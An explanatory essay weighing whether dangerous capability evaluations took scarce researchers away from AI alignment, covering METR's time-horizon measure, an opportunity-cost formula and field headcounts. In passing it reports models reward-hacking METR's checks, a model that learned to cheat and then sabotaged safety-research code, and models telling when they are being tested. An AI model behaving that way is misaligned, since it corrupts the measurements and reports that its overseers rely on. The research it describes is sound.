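# Did dangerous capability evaluations draw scarce researchers away from AI alignment?

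## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what counts as alignment research?

A dangerous capability evaluation ("evaluation" or "eval" for short) tests whether an AI model could do something that enables serious harm, such as aiding a cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting autonomously for long periods. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe do both kinds of work, and from about 2022 many of them took jobs in evaluation. Critics say this took away people whom alignment research could not spare.

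Roughly, an evaluator measures a model without changing it, while an alignment researcher tries to change how models behave or to learn something that would let others do so. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap, partly because some tests measure how well aligned a model is.

### A worked example: METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that publishes a widely shared chart of how long a task AI models can complete. METR starts this work from a threat, and its main concern is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act in ways people did not want and can no longer stop. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR committed to finding better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and it included the automation of AI research in that work. In some economic models, AI agents doing AI research could compress many years of progress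 into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. That would leave little time to notice a problem and fix it.

Nobody can test for such an outcome directly, so as a stand-in METR measures how long a skilled human needs for the tasks a model can finish. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases this choice on the observation that AI agents often fail more because they cannot string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any single step.

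According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The professionals start without knowing the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

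Then the testers try to get the model's best performance out of it, a step they call elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR's staff try out scaffolds on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, because a clumsy set-up would make the model look safer than it is. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The thousand or so runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

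Scoring requires human judgment because models sometimes satisfy the automatic checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspect runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide how to treat them. Those decisions can change the result greatly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

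From the scores METR fits a curve for each model. Let *t* be the time a task takes a human and *h* the model's horizon. The fitted probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, and so *h* is the "50% time horizon". Setting the probability at 80% gives a shorter horizon, *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β. If β were 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have one of two and a half hours at 80%.

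A two-hour horizon is easy to misread. It does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours, or that it succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16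 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

METR therefore built longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is nearly fifty times the March 2025 figure, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the human times in the newer set are mostly estimates.

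The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

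METR's tasks may also differ from the work people do in practice. Faisal cites a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam from companies' internal data. At 80% reliability, Naam put the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR's November update partly addressed this problem by including tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Designing evaluations therefore still took people in late 2026, which matters when deciding where scarce researchers should work.

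### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, while alignment evaluations test whether it would. Evidence that a model has a capability doesn't establish that it would use it. Critics of evaluations often confuse the two kinds of test.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was the subject of both kinds of work. METR (2026) tested the model before release on five tasks over ten business days, to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The published summary does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic ran the main alignment test itself, an "automated behavioral audit" described in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The audit puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios and looks for bad conduct, such as taking actions that are hard to reverse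 or exceeding the limits it was given. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the audit.

Capability tests and alignment tests use nearly opposite methods. In a capability test, a model that refuses to try reveals little about its ability, so testers push it as hard as they can and may first remove some of its good behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes testing a variant with reduced safety training to find out how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. In an alignment test, the tester has to set up a situation in which the model could misbehave, without telling it to, and see what it does, because a model that misbehaves on orders shows little beyond obedience.

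This gives alignment tests a particular weakness, because a model that recognises the set-up may behave well only during the test. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell which kind of test they are in, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like bait. The study also shows that METR's staff do not work only on capabilities.

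### What alignment researchers do

Much alignment research concerns training methods, the procedures that shape a model's behaviour. For example, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding exercises during training. The model then misbehaved in quite different settings, in ways such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. One remedy was simply to tell the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. The model still cheated there, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, plausibly because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious in general.

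Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas to see whether it had memorised the answer or worked it out in steps. They found activity inside the model that represented "Texas", as a step between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity that represents "California", the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model used this intermediate step. Researchers hope that similar methods will one day show whether a model is being honest.

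Theorists, often using mathematics, work on problems that may not yet have arisen in practice, such as how people could supervise an AI whose work they cannot check. A long-standing proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and break a hard question into easier ones until a human can judge. But a dishonest debater can, with little computation, break the question up so that its honest opponent would need an impossible amount of computation to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes new debate rules and proves that, given certain assumptions about how stable the argument is, the honest side can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

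Irving worked on that proof while at the UK AI Security Institute, which is known mainly for testing models. Counting evaluation and alignment researchers by organisation will therefore misclassify some of them.

### Where the evaluation organisations came from

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment work. It became independent in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier evaluated techniques for supervising AI systems at OpenAI, according to her staff biography at METR. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, focuses on whether models deceive the people who oversee them, so many of its tests concern alignment as much as capability. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI)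 in February 2025. It tests companies' models, often before release, and also carries out and funds other safety research.

All three took shape within about two years because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made rapid progress widely visible, and governments wanted someone to tell them what the models could do. Companies were also starting to make if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards or pause if a model shows a given dangerous capability. In September 2023, Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was initially built on such commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by May 2024, when sixteen companies signed similar pledges at a summit in Seoul.

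A promise of this sort is empty unless someone can tell whether its condition has been met, and the answer can change with each new model. In the Opus 5.5 system card, for example, Anthropic treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and deploys it with expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Two months later, Newsroom America mentioned a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Because these results were so close to a threshold, companies and governments had good reason to keep hiring people who could measure such capabilities.

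### Opportunity cost

In economics, the opportunity cost of putting a person or a sum of money to one use is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose a gardener has one free Saturday and can earn £60 mowing a lawn or £80 pruning a hedge. If she mows the lawn, the opportunity cost is the £80 she could have earned, so she has chosen badly even though she gets paid. But if the hedge's owner was about to cancel anyway, she gave up nothing by mowing. And if another gardener prunes the hedge just as well, the first gardener still earns £20 less than she could have, but her choice doesn't affect the hedge.

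The opportunity cost to AI safety of an evaluation job is the most valuable work its holder would otherwise have done, minus whatever someone else does in their place. Hiring a researcher who would have spent the year on a training method like Anthropic's leaves a gap in alignment research, at least until someone fills it, but hiring one who would have built advertising software does not.

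## What does the opportunity-cost argument claim, and who has made it?

The case that evaluation cost alignment research too much rests on five premises:

1. Evaluation organisations, and evaluation teams inside companies and governments, hired a substantial number of people.
2. Without those jobs, many of these people would have done alignment research.
3. Nobody equally good took the places they would have filled.
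4. Their skills would have carried over to alignment research.
5. The research they would have done was worth more than the evaluations they did.

The argument depends on all five premises. For example, losing dozens of good people from alignment research could still have been worthwhile if their evaluations led companies to hold back dangerous models. Most of the premises can be partly true, and a formula helps to show how much that matters.

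### A formula for the loss

Let *L* be the net loss to AI safety from one evaluation job. Then

$$L = p \cdot f \cdot (1-r) \cdot A + (1-p) \cdot O - E - S$$

where

- *p* is the chance that the evaluator would otherwise have done alignment research;
- *f*, for fungibility, is how productive they would have been at it, compared with a typical alignment researcher;
- *r*, for replaceability, is the share of their missing output that the person hired instead makes up;
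- *A* is the value of a typical alignment researcher's work;
- *O* is the value of whatever else they might have done, such as campaigning for regulation or writing advertising software;
- *E* is the direct value of the evaluation work;
- *S* is its benefit to alignment research, for example when alignment researchers use a test that evaluators built.

Multiplying *L* by the number of evaluators gives the loss to the whole field.

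Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. If *A* is 1 and *O* is 0, the loss is measured in alignment researchers. If every evaluator would have done alignment research, would have been as good at it as anyone, and left a gap that nobody filled, then *p* and *f* are 1 and *r* is 0. The field then loses one alignment researcher for each evaluator, before subtracting *E* and *S*. But if *p* is 0.4, *f* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, the loss per evaluator is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.14, which is one alignment researcher for about every seven evaluators.

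Even under assumptions that mostly favour the critics, with *p* and *f* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.2, the loss is 0.51, about half of what a simple headcount would suggest.

The result can also change sign easily. If the evaluations are worth 0.1 and help alignment research by another 0.05, the loss of 0.14 becomes a gain of 0.01. But if the evaluators who would not have gone into alignment research would have done other work worth 0.2 each, that adds 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, to the loss, and the job is a net loss of 0.11. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within a few hundredths, so if the true values are anywhere near the invented ones, the formula cannot settle whether evaluation jobs did net harm.

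Using the average *f* can also be misleading. Suppose four of ten evaluators are former alignment researchers with an *f* of 1, who would have stayed in alignment, and the other six are engineers with an *f* of 0.5, who would not have entered it. The average *f* is 0.7, which with an *r* of 0.5 gives the same loss as before, 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.14. But the engineers' *f* is irrelevant, because they would not have done alignment research. The calculation should use only the four researchers' *f*, which gives a loss of 0.4 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.2. Experienced alignment researchers are probably the most likely to have stayed in alignment, and perhaps the hardest to replace, so an estimate based on the average evaluator will tend to be too low.

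The formula compares the actual world with one in which evaluation jobs did not exist. A researcher with a job offer faces a different comparison, because if they turn down METR, METR can hire the runner-up and most of the evaluation work happens anyway. If the person who fills an empty alignment post leaves another useful post to do so, the true *r* is also lower than it appears from looking at the alignment post alone.

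### The best-known complaint is about advocacy

The best-known critics of evaluation mainly complain that it took people, money and attention away from campaigning for regulation, rather than from alignment research.

The dispute goes back at least to October 2023, a month after Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was helping to get other companies to adopt such policies. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. Since it wasn't, he favoured RSPs as a compromise. He thought people who saw the risks as small or far off might still agree that a company should pause under certain conditions, and he expected that wider agreement to make good regulation easier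 to pass. He added that RSPs alone would not be enough.

A reader called Akash objected in the comments that the politics had changed. Prominent scientists were now warning about AI, the British government was about to host a summit on it, and governments might accept something stricter than a promise to stop once a model proved dangerous. Akash thought too much of the community's best talent had gone into RSPs and AI companies, and that more people should join groups pressing for stronger measures, such as the Center for AI Policy and Conjecture.

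Karnofsky replied that he disagreed with the implication that RSPs had "sucked up a lot of talent". He said that only a handful of people had been working out the commitments when Akash wrote, and that most of them would otherwise have worked on evaluations or on other things short of campaigning for an immediate pause.

Karnofsky's denial covers only the people who draft commitments. In the same sentence, he granted that evaluations had attracted many people and a lot of momentum. He also guessed what the drafters would otherwise have done, but not what the much larger number of evaluators would have done.

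In February 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued more broadly that about three years earlier, people worried about AI risk had to choose between two political strategies. They could tell governments that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for laws to slow it down immediately. Or they could ask companies and governments for if-then commitments, which would require little until a model became dangerous. Evaluators at METR and Apollo would supply the "if", and people working inside companies and governments would supply the "then".

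Habryka believed that most of the AI safety community's resources had gone into if-then commitments (he later guessed around 60% of talent and funding). He called this the decision that had most affected where people in the field worked, and said that evaluation had become the most popular and prestigious thing to do. He thought the plan had failed because no company or country had really bound itself and no clear tests existed to trigger a commitment. He wanted people to switch to direct regulation, such as legal liability for harms caused by AI and moratoriums on building data centres. He also wanted more of them simply to tell policymakers that AI might destroy humanity.

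This is an opportunity-cost argument, but the lost alternative is advocacy. When the discussion turned to how many technical safety researchers METR had hired, a number METR's side disputed, Habryka said he had never meant to limit his claim to them. He considered technical safety work among the less valuable things an extra person could do, and thought people with entrepreneurial or communication skills mattered more. In the formula's terms, he puts *A* low and *O* high. So anyone who cites Habryka as evidence that evaluation harmed alignment research is citing someone who rejects one of that argument's premises, or at least cares little about it.

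His version also has to assume that evaluators would have been good advocates. The formula discounts an evaluator's alternative in alignment research by *f* but applies no such discount to *O*, and an engineer who is good at building test suites might be a poor advocate. Some evaluators have backgrounds in policy or grantmaking and could probably have made the switch. For the rest, *O* should be the value of the advocacy they themselves would have done. *O* also depends on whether the advocacy would have worked. One participant in the discussion replied to Habryka that governments had shown even less interest in slowing AI down directly than in conditional rules. If so, the lost campaigning may have been worth little.

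In March 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), went further than Habryka. The adviser argued that evaluation is harmful, should receive no more investment, and should perhaps stop altogether. The adviser's main claim was that evaluations are useful only where a law forbids companies to build or release dangerous systems, that no such law exists, and that evaluation work crowds out the effort to pass one. As evidence, the adviser cited Apollo's published theory of change (how its work is supposed to reduce risk), which assumes that regulations will require independent audits and action when the results are worrying.

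The adviser had two further objections. One was that evaluators leave it to the public to show that a system is dangerous, when the company ought to show that it is safe. The other was that evaluators are less independent than they claim, because AI companies control their access to models and the two groups share staff and friends. Both objections would apply even if every evaluator would otherwise have done nothing useful, so they concern *E*, the direct value of the work, which the adviser seems to think is negative. Only the crowding-out claim is about opportunity cost, and it is the adviser's least developed point. The adviser did not estimate how many evaluators would otherwise have campaigned, and one reader asked how evaluations take anything away from passing laws.

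Other readers thought that evaluation and regulation help each other. A legislature can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run, and it is easier to make existing tests compulsory than to invent new ones. If so, some of the people who seem to have left advocacy were still contributing to it. Several readers objected that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act. The adviser also recommended ControlAI as a better place for readers' time and money, and had an obvious but openly declared interest in doing so.

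The complaint about advocacy can extend to all research. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) puts the ratio in American AI safety at about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and attributes it partly to the higher status of research. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". The argument's author, who runs a think tank that does outreach to policymakers, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. If the argument is right, moving every evaluator into alignment research would do nothing about the main shortage, which is in advocacy.

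### The complaint about alignment research

Explicit claims that evaluation took people from alignment research are harder to find. Several writers make parts of the argument, and a reader who combines them can easily come away thinking that somebody has made all of it.

One part of the opportunity-cost argument is that alignment researchers are scarce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) contrasts perhaps 100,000 researchers worldwide making machine learning more capable with about 300 working on alignment. OpenAI's team for scalable alignment, or methods meant to keep working as models grow more capable, had about seven people. In a field that small, losing a few dozen researchers could matter a great deal.

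Nguyen and Barnett (2026) came closest to stating the argument in full three years later, in *PSA*. They had met someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community was working out how to align superintelligent systems, and they wanted to correct that impression. Their very short list of those who did so directly included the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They wrote that much of the rest of the community did indirect work, and their first example was capability evaluations.

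Nguyen and Barnett did not conclude that alignment researchers had left for evaluation work, although it would be easy to draw that conclusion from their list. They said that they were not necessarily calling the situation a mistake, and pointed out that neither of them worked on alignment. They later added that their original title had been needlessly provocative. Their list describes what people were doing in June 2026, so it cannot by itself show what those people would have done without evaluation jobs.

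The list also depends on a strict definition. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that probably a few hundred people did what he would call direct alignment work. He counted research on supervising models, on how they generalise from their training, and on interpretability, because he expected many of its lessons to carry over to more powerful systems. If only methods that would work on a superintelligence count as alignment research, very few people do any, and *p* is tiny for almost everybody, evaluators included. On Christiano's broader definition *p* is higher, but more people also remain in alignment, so the field looks less depleted. A critic can't consistently use the strict definition to show that alignment is short of people and the broad one to show that evaluators would have joined it.

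A commenter on *PSA* offered another explanation of where people went, a "silent shift" from alignment to "meta-alignment", meaning work that does not try to solve the problem but should help someone else solve it later. The commenter put most of the research at Anthropic and Redwood Research in that category, along with much recent interpretability work. On this view, work on the central problem became rarer partly because researchers changed their own approach, which might have happened even if there had been no evaluation jobs.

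*The Field of AI Alignment* describes a third possibility, that people leave alignment research because they find the problem too hard. It imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, learns why the problem is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance, a field that overlaps with evaluation. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets modest but tangible results, and stays. If many evaluators resemble Alice, then evaluation jobs did not draw them out of alignment research. Without those jobs they would probably have found other governance work, so their *p* is low. Still, Alice understands the problem better than Bob does, and a field that keeps losing people like her has a serious problem that abolishing evaluation would not solve.

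A rough history of the field also suggests that evaluations did not replace older research wholesale. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) collects events in each line of research and counts them by year. Between 2021 and 2024, evaluations and other new directions joined the older ones, which mostly continued. The counts depend on which events the project happened to collect, so they are a poor measure of how much work was done. Even an accurate count would not show whether evaluations slowed alignment research, which could have grown every year and still have grown faster without the competition.

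Other critics doubt that the displaced research was worth having. Interpretability is one of the fields that would have lost researchers to evaluations, but it has also been accused of diverting them. *A rocket interpretability analogy* suggests that commercial incentives steer idealistic people towards safety work, including interpretability, that companies can reuse to build better products.

*What just happened?* makes a similar case about training methods, with more historical detail. It says that OpenAI researchers who cared about alignment did much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. That work led to a model called InstructGPT. Others joined a project called WebGPT, partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest. OpenAI built ChatGPT using ideas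 and code from both, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano, who helped to develop the feedback method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. If he is wrong, *A* was negative for some of the best-known alignment research of those years, and an evaluation job that kept someone away from such work did good. The five premises assume that alignment research is valuable, which some of the field's harshest critics no longer accept.

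### Charity money for work that companies would do anyway

Quinn, a forum writer, argued that philanthropists should not pay for evaluations that the market will supply free. AI companies need tests to improve their products, Quinn reasoned, so they will build many of them whether or not charities do. Quinn still saw a reasonable case for charities to fund evaluations, since good measurements might persuade policymakers where impressions would not. But Quinn wanted funders to ask whether a company would have made each proposed test anyway, and suspected that this was true of many tests from nonprofits. Another worry was that every new test gives companies another score to compete over, which would speed up the race. Quinn presented the argument tentatively and invited readers to say where it went wrong.

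If Quinn is right, *E* should include only evaluations that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the charity's test is worth 0.5 and there is an 80% chance that a company would otherwise have built an equally good one. The charity's test then adds only 0.1 on average.

The critics' argument is easier to make about money than about people. An engineer at an evaluation organisation may have had no interest in alignment research, but a funder could have spent her salary on someone who did. The complaint about funding therefore depends less on individual evaluators' careers than on whether good alignment projects lacked money and whether another donor would have paid for them. It doesn't apply to organisations like the UK AI Security Institute, which runs on public money that the Treasury would hardly have given to alignment charities instead.

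A company's test also can't always replace an outsider's. A company that is about to sell a model has a reason to prefer reassuring results, and METR justifies its existence in large part by the need for a third party with fewer conflicts of interest. Quinn's objection is strongest for general tests of skill, which companies want anyway, and weaker for outside checks on a company's safety claims.

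One person who replied to Quinn speculated that funders favor evaluations because a grant for one reliably produces something they can point to, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing and a policy campaign may change no policy. The commenter added that AI companies also like evaluations, so paying for them keeps relations friendly. The commenter offered no evidence for these motives, but they would explain how evaluations could attract funding even if their value were modest.

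Critics of low-quality evaluations do not always want less funding for the work. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* says a proposed test should meet four standards: it should have a rigorously measurable result, register gradual progress as well as the crossing of a single threshold, concern a clearly worrying ability, and prompt a useful response. The thread says many proposals fail all four, yet it still supports funding talented people to do evaluations, with changes to how they do them. On this account, evaluation is unusually easy to start and hard to do well, so a few tests probably provide most of the value. The average evaluation could then be worth very little while the best ones are worth doing, and moving the most talented evaluators into alignment research would sacrifice the most valuable tests.

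## How much of the field went into evaluation?

About one in six technical AI safety researchers in 2025 worked at an organisation that mainly does evaluations, according to the best available headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed the technical safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time people as one. He found 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. His "evals" category contains the UK AI Security Institute with 50, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19, for a total of 100 FTEs, or 17% of the field.

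Adding up the rest of his table gives the following picture.

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluation | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Theory and agent foundations | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 69 | 11% |

Evaluation had about eight times as many people as theory of all kinds, the comparison that best supports the critics' case. Theory includes agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Evaluation had somewhat fewer people than interpretability.

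### How far to trust the count

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. A reader soon noticed that one organisation appeared twice, and the corrected version gives an active total of 604, down from 620. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's estimate of 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30.

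Another reader pointed out that McAleese's new figures for past years were much higher than his old ones, and suggested that he might still be missing between a third and a half of the field. McAleese thought the rise came partly from adding organisations and partly from a change in his method. The missing people would make evaluation's share wrong only if he had missed a larger fraction of some groups than of others.

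He probably undercounted safety staff at the large companies, because they rarely publish lists of who works on safety, while independent organisations usually have public team pages. His table gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90, or 15% of the field. Habryka, the critic of if-then commitments, believes that almost half of all safety talent works at Anthropic alone. A separate forum comment, weighting people by talent, puts more than half at the leading AI companies.

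These are impressions, but there is some evidence that 40 is too low for Anthropic. In February 2026 someone at METR listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees who had worked on technical safety for years before joining, and guessed that there were about 30 more whose cases were less clear. A few of those listed may no longer do safety research, but a safety staff of 40 would still leave very little room for newer researchers. McAleese accepted that he might have undercounted the companies' safety staff, partly because many of their employees work on safety only some of the time.

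McAleese counts 514 FTEs outside the companies. If the companies employ the other half of the field, the total would be 1,028, and the three evaluation organisations would make up about 10% of it. Companies also have evaluators, so the overall share would be 15% if one in ten of their safety staff did evaluations, and 22% if one in four did.

The table does not count the companies' evaluators as evaluators, because McAleese gives each organisation a single category. Everyone at Anthropic counts as an interpretability researcher, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams there, including interpretability, a Frontier Red Team that tests for dangerous capabilities, and a team for alignment evaluations. The same rule overcounts evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute, where all 50 people count as evaluators although some of them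 work on debate and other alignment theory. Moving even ten people from evaluation to theory in the table would nearly double the count for theory.

Allowing for these errors, the true share of technical safety staff doing evaluations in 2025 was probably between a tenth and a quarter.

### Counting by research topic

Arb Research's review, published in December 2025, avoids the single-category problem by sorting work by topic, and it gives a rough range of FTEs for most topics. It estimates more than 100 FTEs for evaluations of capabilities in general, 10 to 50 each for evaluations concerning autonomy and those concerning biological and chemical weapons, and 10 to 20 for evaluations of self-replication. For comparison, it estimates 100 to 200 for working out the algorithms inside neural networks, and 50 to 100 for one popular method of splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts.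 Most theory topics have between 1 and 10.

These ranges can't be added together, since one person can appear under several topics. They are also wide, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. Their rough order of size still matches McAleese's, with a hundred people or more in both evaluation and interpretability, and far fewer in theory.

Arb also estimates that more than 500 people at the companies that build AI models work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting the models' behaviour through training. If they count as alignment researchers, and if McAleese's count included none of them, the three evaluation organisations' share falls from 17% to 9%. Habryka excludes most of this work from AI safety because he thinks it has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

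The answer also depends on what counts as evaluation. The evaluation section of the review's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 183 papers and posts. Only 56 of them come under capabilities, autonomy, weapons or self-replication, the four headings closest to dangerous capability evaluation. Another 57 describe attacks meant to make models misbehave. Most of the remaining 70 concern deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and other topics relevant to whether a model is aligned.

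Even 56 is too high, because the list under capabilities includes the same research note twice, an announcement of research funding, and an essay on why misalignment becomes riskier as models improve. A critic who calls all of this "evals" and treats it as a loss to alignment research would be counting a good deal of alignment research as a loss.

### The estimate of 60%

Habryka guessed that around 60% of talent and funding went into if-then commitments. That is more than three times McAleese's figure, but Habryka was estimating something much broader. His 60% covers evaluators and people who drafted commitments inside companies, tried to get governments to adopt them, or did other work the commitments called for. It also includes money and refers to a shift over several years, whereas McAleese counted the staff of organisations at one moment.

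Other participants in the discussion thought 60% was too high even for what Habryka meant. One said he had overlooked a lot of work on understanding and reducing misalignment, such as that of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. This person also said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy he described at least a year earlier. Another doubted that most people in AI safety worked on either evaluations or commitments. They added that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point, because evaluations are useful even without commitments.

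Habryka defended his view by arguing that if almost half the field's talent worked at Anthropic, and most of the company's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then conditional commitments had absorbed a great deal of the field. The second participant replied that this did not sound remotely right, because the RSP had provided a framework for much of the work, but the work would still have made sense without it. Habryka then accepted that he had overstated the ratio, and guessed that the RSP was responsible for about 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic.

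This concession makes the 60% figure hard to defend. If Anthropic has half the field's talent and 15% to 20% of its work was due to the RSP, Anthropic contributes 7.5 to 10 percentage points. The other half of the field would then have to contribute at least 50 points to reach 60%. That would mean practically everyone outside Anthropic was working on conditional commitments, which nobody in the discussion believed.

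Habryka may have meant the 60% to cover only people outside the companies, since he said he was excluding the companies when he remarked on how few places work on misalignment. But 60% of the 514 technical FTEs outside the companies is about 308, three times the staff of METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute combined. The other 200 or so would have to come from organisations that McAleese classes under other headings, such as interpretability and language models. Including policy staff could make up some of the difference. Weighting people by talent could too, because Habryka might think that the most capable people were the most likely to join METR. His estimate is at best an informed impression of where the community's energy went, so it can't be used to measure how many people did evaluations.

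The 15% to 20% figure doesn't measure evaluation work either. Habryka's examples of work that the RSP caused at Anthropic are cybersecurity, communications and the choice of which safeguards to build first. An engineer hired because of the RSP to protect models from theft may never test one.

### Money

No one seems to have published a total for how much funders have spent on evaluation compared with alignment, so the financial half of Habryka's 60% cannot be checked. The best-known funding calls came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023 it asked for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents, despite some worry that benchmarks speed up AI progress. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, but that is the amount offered, not a record of grants, and it may not have been divided equally among the areas.

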